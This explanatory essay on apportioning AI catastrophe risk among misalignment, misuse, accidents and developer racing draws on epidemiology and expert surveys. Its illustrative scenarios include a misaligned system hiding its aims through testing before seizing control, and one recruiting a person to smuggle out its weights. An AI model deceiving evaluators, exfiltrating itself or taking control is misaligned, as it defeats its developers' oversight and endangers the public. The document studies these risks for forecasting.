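# Dividing the Probability of an AI Catastrophe Among Interacting Causes

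## The problem and a worked example

Forecasters often express the danger from advanced artificial intelligence as a single number, the total risk. This is the probability that an AI catastrophe, as the forecaster defines it, happens within a stated period. Forecasters, funders and governments often want to know how much of the total risk comes from people who misuse AI systems, how much from systems that work against their developers' intentions, how much from accidents, and how much from conditions that make the rest worse, such as competition between developers. A factor is anything whose presence may change the total risk. The total is hard to divide because factors interact, and a single catastrophe may need several of them at once. Most of the available measures for dividing it come from epidemiology, causal inference and game theory.

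Suppose two companies are racing to release a more capable AI system. One of them, afraid of coming second, skips a round of safety tests. The system it releases is misaligned, meaning that it pursues an aim its developer never intended. It then does enormous harm that the company's safeguards would have blocked if the company had tested and repaired them. Without the race, the company would have run the tests. If the system had been aligned, the faulty safeguards would have had nothing to stop. The catastrophe therefore required both the race and the misalignment, and the problem is what share to give each. If a cause gets full credit for every catastrophe that would not have happened without it, both get 100% of this one.

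*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a similar scenario, in which competitive pressure and poor safety practice feed each other until someone releases a powerful system that people cannot control. A much smaller case happened in early 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The victim would probably have lived if the brake had been on, or if the engineers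 had not been under pressure to disable it.

An older version of the puzzle comes from medicine, where a worker who smoked and breathed asbestos at work now has lung cancer. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) divide responsibility for the cancer using incidence rates that Hilt and colleagues reported in 1986. Lung cancer occurred in 0.12% of people with neither exposure, 0.95% of those who only smoked, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos and 4.51% of those with both exposures. From these rates, Luo and colleagues assign about 52% of the responsibility to smoking, about 46% to asbestos and the small remainder to background causes. But the split depends on a rule they adopt in advance, under which two active causes take half each, and the incidence rates give no reason to prefer halves over some other division.

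### Four kinds of cause

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), adds that the harm goes against the developer's intent, and gives the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help.

In the same paper, misalignment means that the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. "Knowingly" has a very broad sense here that includes a system whose training left it with a harmful bias that works like an instinct.

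An accident is harm that nobody intended and that the system did not foresee. Shah and colleagues call these cases mistakes. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used "accident" more broadly, for any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, which would include misalignment. The boundaries between these categories remain in dispute.

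An amplifying condition raises the total risk by making other causes more likely or more harmful. The standard example is racing between developers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term "risk amplifiers" for a group that includes race dynamics, corporate indifference and coordination failures. The group also includes accidents, which the definitions above treat as a direct source of harm. The philosopher Toby Ord's related term "existential risk factor" is broader. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines it as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it works through other causes.

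A race is a state of affairs rather than an act or event, but epidemiologists mostly accept that states of affairs can be causes too. *Are social causes so different from all other causes?* points out that they study conditions more often than actions. It cites a textbook definition by Rothman and Greenland, on which a cause of a disease is an event, condition or characteristic that was necessary for the disease at the moment it occurred, with other conditions fixed. By that definition, the race in the opening story is as much a cause as the misaligned system.

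### Probability as a proportion of possible futures

An AI catastrophe on the largest scale will happen once or never, so it is not obvious what a probability of 10% would mean. For a disease, it can mean that 100 of 1,000 similar patients fell ill, but we don't have 1,000 similar Earths in which to count catastrophes. *Interpretations of probability* (Hajek, 2002) lists the single case among the standing problems with equating probabilities with frequencies. Another problem is that the frequency depends on which class of cases one compares. Hajek's survey also includes the interpretation of probability as a rational agent's degree of belief, which fits forecasts about AI better.

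One can still picture a degree of belief as a proportion. Imag­ining the future over the stated period gives a collection of many possible futures consistent with what the forecaster knows today, with more copies of the likelier ones. If 10% of the futures in this collection contain a catastrophe, the total risk is 10%. Each future corresponds to a patient, each factor to an exposure such as smoking, and the catastrophe to the disease. A formula for the proportion of lung cancers that would vanish without smoking then applies to the collection unchanged.

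Climate scientists have already done something similar for single heatwaves and floods. As *DADA* (2015) describes, they estimate the probability of the event in the factual world and in a counterfactual world without the influence in question, then compare the two. Stott and colleagues found in 2004 that human influence very likely accounted for over half the risk of European summers more than 1.6°C warmer than a baseline. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) sets out the same two probabilities.

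AI forecasters have much less evidence than climate scientists, who can run a physical model with and without greenhouse gases, or epidemiologists, whose proportions are counts that a colleague can check. The proportions in a collection of AI futures are judgements. Two careful forecasters may choose quite different proportions, and the one future that occurs will do little to show which of them was right. A measure borrowed from epidemiology makes such judgements consistent with one another but cannot make them accurate, so a 37% share is no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate it.

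### Counterfactuals

Nearly all of the borrowed measures depend on counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have happened had some factor been different. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the example "Bringing an umbrella prevented me from getting wet." This can mean that without the umbrella I would have got wet, or only that I would have been more likely to. Epidemiologists mostly use the weaker, probabilistic sense. Both senses apply to a collection of futures. In each future, the catastrophe either would or would not have happened without the factor, and its probability without the factor is the proportion of futures in which it would have happened.

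*Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) explains that we cannot observe both sides of the comparison, because each person is either exposed or unexposed and we see only the outcome that goes with the exposure they had. Epidemiologists instead compare groups of people, which works only if the groups are alike in the ways that matter. Suzuki gives an invented population in which 39% of exposed people and 30% of unexposed people develop the outcome, a gap of 9 percentage points. But removing the exposure from the exposed people would lower their risk by only 5 points, while exposing the unexposed people would raise theirs by 15. The 9-point gap correctly measures the effect across the whole population, but not within either group, so the size of a cause's effect depends on whose risk is being considered.

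A forecaster can make the same mistake when comparing possible futures. Catastrophe may be more common in futures with an AI race partly because both are more likely if powerful AI is easy to build. Ending the race would then prevent fewer catastrophes than a comparison of futures with and without a race suggests. To estimate the race's effect, the forecaster should compare each future that has a race with the same future with the race removed.

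A forecaster who wants to know what racing adds to the risk of the 2030s should compare that decade with the same decade without racing. Comparing it with an earlier decade would mix racing's effect with the effect of AI systems becoming more capable. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* gives the example of a new road. Comparing pollution-related disease ten years after the road opens with disease today would mix the road's effect with other changes in traffic over the decade.

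### Sorting outcomes and measuring causes

The question "How much of the risk is misalignment?" can be answered by sorting catastrophes into categories or by measuring the effect of a cause. Sorting means assigning each catastrophe to a category by some rule, then counting. If every catastrophe falls into exactly one category, the categories form a partition and the counts add up to the total. Measuring the effect of a cause means comparing the risk with the cause to the risk without it. *Causal decomposition of summary measures of population health* (Mathers 2002) describes both traditions in public health, where sorting is called categorical attribution and measuring is called counterfactual analysis. Categorical attribution gives totals that add up, but it hides the fact that a death may have several causes.

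Sorting works well when the cause of each case can be identified. Devleesschauwer, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Framework for World Health Organization Estimates of the Global Burden*, used it for the viruses, bacteria and parasites in their study of foodborne disease, because doctors can trace an individual illness to the microbe that caused it. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on crops, raises the risk of liver cancer, but a tumour it helped to cause looks the same as other liver tumours, so researchers have to estimate how many cancers there would have been without aflatoxin.

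The two approaches also serve different purposes. A death certificate may list lung cancer, but a count of certificates doesn't show how many deaths tobacco caused. In 2002 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a report that estimated how much death and disability came from the main avoidable causes of disease. A count of AI catastrophes by type would also leave out racing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that discussion of misuse and accidents tends to stop at the last step in the causal chain, the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. In the opening story, considering only the last step would classify the catastrophe as misalignment and omit the race, although stopping the race would have prevented the harm.

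A count by type also doesn't predict what an intervention would achieve. In *Causal Attribution, Counterfactuals and Disease Interventions*, Woodward (2019) argues this about the Global Burden of Disease project, which counts deaths and disability by cause. Attribution figures alone give reliable predictions only if the causes are independent of one another in strong ways, and Woodward thinks they often are not. AI risks seem unlikely to be independent in this way, since Grey and Segerie expect most of them to involve combinations of factors.

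### The hundred-futures example

The example below uses 100 possible futures, each with an AI catastrophe, grouped by the factors that the catastrophe needed. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| What the catastrophe needed | Futures | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment only | 10 | A system hides its aims through a full set of tests, then seizes control after release |
| Misuse only | 10 | Terrorists build a pathogen with a system that its developer released with ordinary care |
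| Misalignment and racing | 35 | A hurried developer skips tests and releases a misaligned system |
| Misuse and racing | 20 | A hurried developer neglects security, and criminals steal a model and attack with it |
| Misalignment and misuse together | 10 | A misaligned system can escape only with the help of a malicious person |
| Either misalignment or misuse (both present, each enough alone) | 10 | A misaligned system and a human attacker each set off a disaster that would have happened without the other |
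| None of the three | 5 | A system makes an honest error while running critical infrastructure |
| **Total** | **100** | |

The case that combines misalignment and misuse comes from Shah and colleagues, who describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious actor to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The theft story follows a chain of events described by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which racing leads a company to cut back on security and its system leaks to someone who wants to do harm. No row lists racing by itself because racing is an amplifying condition, which does its damage through other causes.

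Each row summarizes a set of counterfactuals. In the 35 futures that needed both misalignment and racing, removing either one prevents the catastrophe. In the 10 where either misalignment or misuse would have sufficed, preventing it requires removing both. The rows record only what the catastrophe needed, and other causes may also have been present. For example, a race may well be under way in some of the futures that needed only misalignment, but the catastrophe would have happened without it.

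All 100 futures are catastrophic, so the table doesn't show how large the total risk is. If the total risk were 10%, these would be the 100 catastrophic futures out of 1,000. The example also assumes that no factor ever prevents a catastrophe, which could be false. In some futures, a rival's scrutiny might expose a dangerous system before its release, and ending the race would do harm in those futures. Luo and colleagues similarly assume that neither smoking nor asbestos ever protects anyone from lung cancer.

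Their worker's cancer could belong to one of several similar groups: cancers that needed both exposures, cancers that needed one in particular, cancers for which either was enough, and cancers that would have occurred anyway. Even with good data, researchers cannot say exactly how large each group is. With the incidence rates above, the formulas of Luo and colleagues imply that, among workers with both exposures, between 67% and 79% of cancers needed both, and between 0% and 12% were cancers for which either was enough. With AI there are no incidence rates to narrow the range, so a forecaster who fills in a table like this one has to judge the size of every row.

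## Sorting each catastrophe into one category

The seven rows of the hundred-futures table form a partition: they cover every catastrophe, and no two of them overlap. The probabilities of the categories must therefore sum to the total risk, because each catastrophic future adds to one category and to no other. For categories C₁ to Cₙ:

P(catastrophe) = P(C₁) + P(C₂) + … + P(Cₙ)

If the total risk is 10%, each of the 100 futures represents 0.1 percentage points. The row for misalignment and racing then accounts for 3.5 points, and all seven rows add up to 10.

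Someone who asks how much of the risk is misalignment wants fewer than seven categories. Merging rows is easy until the forecaster reaches the 20 futures that involve both misalignment and misuse. If those count under both headings, misalignment gets 65 and misuse gets 50. Adding the five futures that needed neither makes 120 catastrophes in 100 futures. Subtracting the overlap restores the total:

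P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

But the formula gives no reason to subtract the 20 from misalignment rather than from misuse. A partition therefore needs a rule that assigns every mixed case to one side, and the facts of a catastrophe don't determine that rule. A separate "mixed" category would avoid the choice, but it would leave a fifth of the risk unassigned. The number of possible combinations also doubles with each added factor, so ten factors allow 1,024.

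Many published lists of AI risks don't place every risk in exactly one category. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of existing classifications, found that many prioritize wide coverage over mutual exclusivity, so one risk can belong to several categories. Others are short and leave risks out. Either kind of list can work well as a checklist, but percentages assigned to its entries need not add up to any particular total.

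A percentage is also hard to interpret when nobody has stated the sorting rule. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird lists five things this could cover:

- systems that don't try to do what their operators want
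- systems that try and make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator
- systems that serve the values people think they have rather than the ones they truly have
- systems that do harm as a by-product of their intended function, for example by destabilising nuclear deterrence

Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 covered all five or only some of them. If it covered only some, the total risk from AI could be well above 10%.

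### Rules for mixed cases

One possible rule sorts catastrophes by who intended harm. Shah and colleagues group risks roughly this way. In misuse the user is the adversary, in misalignment the AI system is, and in mistakes there is no adversary. They add structural risks, which arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems when no single one is at fault. They draw the lines here because the categories need different defences. Developers keep hostile people out by restricting access to a model and guarding its weights, whereas a hostile AI system calls for better training and close monitoring.

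Shah and colleagues say their risk areas are not a categorization, because the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights, both intend harm, so a rule that sorts catastrophes by who intends harm gives no answer. Shah and colleagues would use defences from both areas. That is sensible for an engineer, but a forecaster dividing 100% among the categories still has to choose where to put this case.

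Their definition of structural risk excludes any harm that a single change would have prevented, whether to one person's actions, one AI system's aims or the safeguards around that system. In the 35 futures that needed both misalignment and racing, aligning the one system would have prevented the catastrophe, so none of them counts as structural, even though ending the race would also have prevented every one.

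Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort by who is accountable, and their scheme is a true partition. They borrow a method from safety engineers, who trace possible failures through a tree of questions, and ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology:

1. Was a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating it? If not, the harm counts as diffusion of responsibility.
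2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, they showed willful indifference.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponization from criminal weaponization.

Every societal-scale harm falls into exactly one of six types, but misalignment is no longer a category. The company in the opening story skipped its tests and released a misaligned system. The same damage from that system would count as "worse than expected" if the company failed to see the danger, and as willful indifference if it saw the danger and went ahead. Critch and Russell warn that a classification can cover every harm without being useful. For example, sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered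 day of the month would cover them all but teach us nothing.

A third approach is to choose the category by a cause's position in the causal chain. The last-step rule that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticise makes the opening story a case of misalignment. Medical statisticians start from the first cause instead. *Global, regional, and national life expectancy, all-cause mortality, and cause-specific mortality* explains that the Global Burden of Disease study for 2015 assigns each death to its underlying cause, the one that started the series of events leading to death. The WHO's definition, which *Orphanhood and caregiver death among children in the United States* quotes, also allows the underlying cause to be the circumstances of an accident or act of violence. The underlying-cause rule would probably classify the opening story as racing.

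The medical rule works because doctors choose from an agreed list of causes, so they know how far back to trace. Forecasters of AI risk have no such list, so a forecaster looking for whatever started the chain could go back a long way. The race in the opening story, for example, had causes of its own, perhaps investors' expectations or rivalry between governments.

### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

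The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that sorting catastrophes into accidents and misuse does real damage. He says the word "accident" suggests something unpredictable and absolves people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests someone who set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Krueger expects most of the risk to come from somewhat selfish people who will accept some chance of disaster in return for a large personal benefit. He considers the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, like climate change.

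Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that calling something an "accident" can assign blame quite well when a company releases a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point and conceded that there was a rhetorical argument for avoiding "structural", but still thought it was often the better description. Krueger said that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

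Much of this disagreement is about what the words suggest, which evidence about AI can't settle. Several commenters said that "accident" simply means an unintended result, which seems right for everyday English. Krueger's objection to dividing risks into accident and misuse is harder to answer. Steven Byrnes, who defended the word "accident", agreed that the dichotomy is a poor one for risks such as a war in which two countries each use advanced AI to win and humanity dies in the crossfire. Each system does what its side wants, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse.

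Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, defended the dichotomy and gave an explicit rule for breaking ties. If someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but fails to align the system, the catastrophe counts as an accident. Bensinger reasoned that the would-be dictator's aims make no difference when the system doesn't carry them out, and that events would unfold much as in other accidents. The rule is clear, but it systematically moves cases from misuse to accident.

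In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone treat structure mainly as a perspective from which one can examine any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, asking what proportion of the risk is structural makes no sense, but one can still ask how much incentives contributed to a particular risk, or how much changing them would reduce it. They sometimes find it useful to discuss types of risk that arise mostly from structural factors, but the two types they describe overlap with accidents and misuse, so these types could not be categories in a partition. Clarke later considered sorting catastrophes by whether they came mostly from incompetence, malice or incentives, but found it unclear what "mostly" would mean. Another comment under their post uses a scale from law that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence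 to pure accident. This scale would separate Krueger's careless developers from his villains, but it sorts by what people knew and wanted, as Critch and Russell do, so it has no category for racing.

### Sorting the hundred futures

If the categories are misalignment, misuse and "neither", 45 of the hundred futures belong to misalignment under any rule: the 10 that needed only misalignment and the 35 that needed both misalignment and racing. Another 30 belong to misuse and 5 to neither. The remaining 20 are mixed cases, and whether misalignment or misuse is larger depends on the tie-break used for them. If all 20 go to misalignment, as they would if one extended Bensinger's tie-break to them, misalignment gets 65 and misuse 30. If they all go to misuse, misalignment gets 45 and misuse 50.

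Racing was necessary for the catastrophe in 55 of the futures, but the forecaster has assigned none of them to it. The forecaster could add a racing category and put those 55 in it. This would move 35 futures out of misalignment and 20 out of misuse, making racing the largest category.

| Sorting rule | Misalignment | Misuse | Racing | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No racing category; mixed cases go to misalignment | 65 | 30 | – | 5 |
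| No racing category; mixed cases go to misuse | 45 | 50 | – | 5 |
| Racing takes all it was needed for; mixed cases go to misalignment | 30 | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| Racing takes all it was needed for; mixed cases go to misuse | 10 | 30 | 55 | 5 |

Every line adds up to 100, but misalignment's share ranges from 10 to 65. Two forecasters could give 10 and 65 as misalignment's share while agreeing about every one of the hundred futures.

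Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models about existential catastrophe and had each name the most likely primary cause. The choices, taken from Hendrycks and colleagues, were malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AI. Kauk acknowledged in the prompt that the causes can interact and told the models to choose the most important driver. Rogue AI received 88% of the answers, the race 10%, organizational failures 1% and malicious use almost none.

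These percentages measure how often the models chose each cause, not each cause's share of the risk. A model that estimated rogue AI would be the main cause of 40% of catastrophes and each of the others 20% would answer "rogue AI" every time. If all 241 models gave the same estimates, rogue AI would get 100% of the answers but only 40% of the risk. "Most important driver" is also a vague tie-break, since the opening story fits the prompt's descriptions of both a race that compels companies to release unsafe systems and a system that people cannot control. Kauk adds that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes polls of experts.

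### The 2021 survey

The experts themselves had faced a similar sorting task some years before. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The results came out in 2021. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, on a broad definition of "due to AI", and then give the probability of each of these scenarios:

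- **Superintelligence.** A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
- **Influence-seeking systems.** Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humanity loses control once they are capable enough.
- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
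- **War.** People cause the catastrophe deliberately in a war that AI has made worse, and it would not have happened without developments in AI.
- **Misuse.** One or more people or groups intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe.
- **Other scenarios.**

Two of the descriptions contained tie-breaks. "Easy-to-measure goals" excluded any case in which one of the first two scenarios also occurred. "Misuse" excluded misuse in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI. An attack with an AI-designed weapon would therefore count as misuse in a war that would have happened anyway but not in a war that AI had brought about, so its category depends on what caused the war. The survey had no similar clause for racing, so a misaligned system released in a hurry because of a race would count under one of the misalignment scenarios.

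The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The six medians therefore sum to between 70% and 82.5%. People's estimates of parts can fail to add up for psychological reasons, but medians can sum to less than 100% even when every respondent's answers sum to exactly 100%. Suppose three forecasters divide the risk among three categories, and each gives 80% to a different category and 10% to each of the others. The median for every category is 10%, so the medians sum to 30%. The means are 33⅓% each and sum to 100%.

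The same effect appears in the survey. The medians for the three misalignment scenarios sum to at most 37.5%, but when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett added up each respondent's answers for the three, the median total was 50%. The 50% is the right figure for the typical respondent's view of misalignment as a whole, and adding the published medians would understate it by at least a quarter.

Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. The median respondent's confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In a discussion below the results, the survey's organisers acknowledged several limitations, especially over whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive, and advised readers to treat the numbers with caution. The answers are best read as a record of what specialists thought in 2020.

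### Sorting outcomes instead of causes

Mixed cases are much less of a problem if the categories describe what happened rather than why. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, do this exactly. They distinguish a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about, C, from a permanent existential outcome, E. The outcome E means human extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many catastrophes would not lead to E, because people might recover. E could also come about without any such catastrophe, if people handed over control gradually. If Q is the probability of avoiding E given that C has happened, then

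P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C has a probability of 20%, that the chance of avoiding E after C is 70%, and that gradual loss of control without C has a probability of 4%. The catastrophe branch contributes 20% × (1 − 70%) = 6%, so the total is 6% + 4% = 10%. The formula does not assume that the causes are independent. The two branches cannot overlap, because C either happens or doesn't, however much the causes within each branch interact.

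Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a measure can lower Q while making the world safer. Suppose a measure cuts the probability of C from 20% to 10%, mostly by preventing catastrophes from which people would have recovered, and the catastrophe branch falls from 6% to 5%. Half of the remaining catastrophes then end in E, so Q drops from 70% to 50%, and someone who looked only at Q would think the measure had failed.

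None of this divides the risk among misalignment, misuse and racing. For causes, Sienicki and Sienicki define four scores, for autonomous misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competitive pressure, and combine them as

ρ(catastrophe) = Φ(ρ(misalignment), ρ(misuse), ρ(organizational), ρ(competitive))

Here each ρ is a rough score, not a probability, and Φ is whatever function would properly combine the scores. The paper leaves Φ unspecified because the pathways are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. For example, competition may weaken safeguards, and misuse may involve autonomous systems. A usable Φ would have to account for how much the pathways overlap and how each affects the others, which is most of what a forecaster dividing the risk would want to know.

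### Competing risks

Even a perfect partition can mislead readers about what would happen if one category disappeared. *Statistical approaches to identifying significant differences in predictive performance* defines a competing risk as an event that prevents the event of interest from occurring. For example, a patient who dies of a heart attack cannot later die of cancer. Likewise, a catastrophe that ends human civilization prevents all later ones, so the categories record only which came first.

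Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a misuse catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening in the 2030s and that, if it doesn't happen, a misalignment catastrophe has a 50% chance in the 2040s. Out of 100 possible futures, 20 end in misuse and 40 of the remaining 80 end in misalignment, so the total risk is 60%. If misuse is impossible, all 100 futures reach the 2040s and 50 of them end in misalignment. Eliminating the 20% risk of misuse lowers the total by only 10 points, because half of the 20 futures that would have ended in misuse end in misalignment instead. Those 10 futures belong in the row of the hundred-futures example where either misalignment or misuse is enough, even though only one disaster would occur in each.

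The same thing happens when both dangers are present throughout. Let a misalignment catastrophe have a constant rate a per year and a misuse catastrophe a constant rate b, with the two independent. Over T years, the probability that a misalignment catastrophe comes first is

a / (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)T))

and the risk that remains if misalignment is impossible is 1 − e^(−bT). With rates of 3% and 1% a year over 20 years, the total risk is 55.1%, of which misalignment makes up 41.3 points and misuse 13.8. Without misalignment, the risk from misuse rises to 18.1%, because the world is exposed to it for longer. The total falls by 36.9 points rather than 41.3. With rates a tenth as high, the total is 7.7%, misalignment's share is 5.8 points, and eliminating it lowers the total by 5.7. Competing risks therefore matter a good deal to a forecaster who thinks catastrophe more likely than not, and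 hardly at all to one who puts the total below 10%, at least when the rates are steady.

Medical researchers sometimes confuse the two quantities. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* warns that a common way of estimating how many patients will experience an event treats those who had a different event first as if they were still at risk. The result has been interpreted as the probability of the event in an ideal world where the other events don't exist. In the two-decade example, the same mistake would turn a 40% risk of a misalignment catastrophe into a 50% risk.

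Demographers use a cause-deleted life table to calculate an ideal world in which one cause of death is eliminated. They set the death rate from that cause to zero, hold the rates from all other causes constant and work out how much longer people would live. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death* applies this method to ten Latin American countries and cautions that the result is a counterfactual exercise, not a forecast.

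Holding the other rates constant is a strong assumption, because some ways of preventing the first cause also change those rates. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) uses the epidemiologist Sander Greenland's example of a lifelong heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. If he had never smoked, his risk of heart disease would also have been lower, and he might have lived much longer. If chemotherapy had cured the cancer, his other risks would have stayed the same, and he might have lived only a little longer.

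With AI, reducing one risk could even raise others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an aligned system with general, human-like abilities would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, since it would do what a malicious person asked. They think alignment methods that avoid this are possible in principle, but that many current ones plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. But a slower, more careful race might reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse.

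## Expert estimates of the parts that exceed the whole

Forecasters and survey respondents often estimate the probability of a catastrophe separately for each danger, such as misalignment, misuse or an accident. These estimates can add up to more than the total risk, either because the dangers overlap and the same catastrophe is counted twice, or because the forecaster has misjudged some of them. Analysts can correct exactly for overlap but only partly for errors of judgement.

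### Correcting for overlap

In the hundred-futures example with a total risk of 10%, a forecaster who answered separate questions perfectly would give 6.5% for misalignment, 5% for misuse and 0.5% for catastrophes that involve neither. These estimates add up to 12% because the 20 mixed futures, which involve both misalignment and misuse, are counted twice. All three estimates are correct even though their sum exceeds the total risk. Some measures of a cause's contribution can likewise properly add up to more than 100%.

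Subtracting the overlap once, as in the previous section, is the two-event case of a general rule called inclusion–exclusion:

P(misalignment or misuse) = 6.5% + 5% − 2% = 9.5%

Adding the 0.5% that involves neither restores the total of 10%. With three events, subtracting the overlap of each pair removes the futures that belong to all three entirely, so the rule adds them back:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

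The correction requires an estimate of the overlap, which is 2% in the example. Treating the events as independent and multiplying their probabilities (6.5% × 5%) would underestimate the overlap at about 0.3% and give a total of 11.7%.

The total can't be larger than the sum of the parts or smaller than the largest part, however much the parts overlap. If someone gives 8% for misalignment catastrophes and 5% for AI catastrophes of every kind, the two estimates contradict each other. But if the parts add up to more than the total, the estimates may still be consistent, unless the survey defined the parts so that they can't overlap.

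### How the description changes the answer

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A depends on how much support, or evidence, people can bring to mind for each:

judged probability = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

"An accidental death" covers drownings, electrocutions and traffic accidents whether or not anyone lists them. But people usually assign a higher probability to a description that lists these causes, because it reminds them of cases they would otherwise overlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9, so the judged probability is 10%. If naming misalignment, misuse, accidents and "anything else" raises the support for a catastrophe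 to 1.5, the judged probability becomes 1.5/10.5, or about 14%, although the event is the same.

People might reasonably take a detailed description as a hint that the researcher thinks the cases it describes are common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A telephone number gives no such hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

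Estimates that sum to more than 100% are a common error but not an inevitable one. The theory predicts that the probabilities people give two opposite hypotheses will sum to 100%, and that the excess appears when they judge three or more hypotheses separately. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found sums both above and below 100% for pairs of opposites.

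An earlier experiment shows how much people can miss when a list is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. For *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein drew one for a car that won't start. Its seven branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 such cases and say how many belonged to each branch. Other groups did the same with a tree that lacked three of these branches.

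People who saw the full tree put 7.8% of cases under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. When those three branches were missing, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%, and people assigned the rest to the remaining named branches. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" was still only about half what it should have been.

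Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give too little probability to a fault tree's "other" branch: that missing causes don't come to mind, that the branches are ambiguous, and that people find the tree credible. Any of these could affect a survey about AI. If a survey lists only misalignment, misuse and "other", respondents will probably give "other" too little.

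The 1978 experiment also found that adding detail to the branches made little difference, but presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. A longer explanation of misuse might therefore change the answers very little, while listing "misuse by criminals" and "misuse by governments" separately could raise the combined figure for misuse.

### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen offered a different explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They found that people's probabilities tend towards equal shares for whatever categories are listed, an effect they called partition dependence. They suggested that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

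The wording of a question can suggest the categories even without a list. When people are asked whether next Sunday will be hotter than every other day that week, they tend to think of two possibilities and give Sunday a probability closer to one half. When they are asked which day will be hottest, they tend to think of seven and give Sunday a probability closer to one seventh. Similarly, "Will AI cause human extinction?" suggests two possibilities, whereas a question about which of several dangers will destroy humanity, if any does, suggests more.

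A simple model treats each answer as a weighted average of what the person believes and an equal share. Suppose a forecaster believes that 60% of the risk comes from misalignment, 30% from misuse and 10% from accidents, and that equal shares get a weight of 0.3. With three categories, the answers are:

- misalignment: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 33⅓% = 52%
- misuse: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 33⅓% = 31%
- accidents: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 33⅓% = 17%

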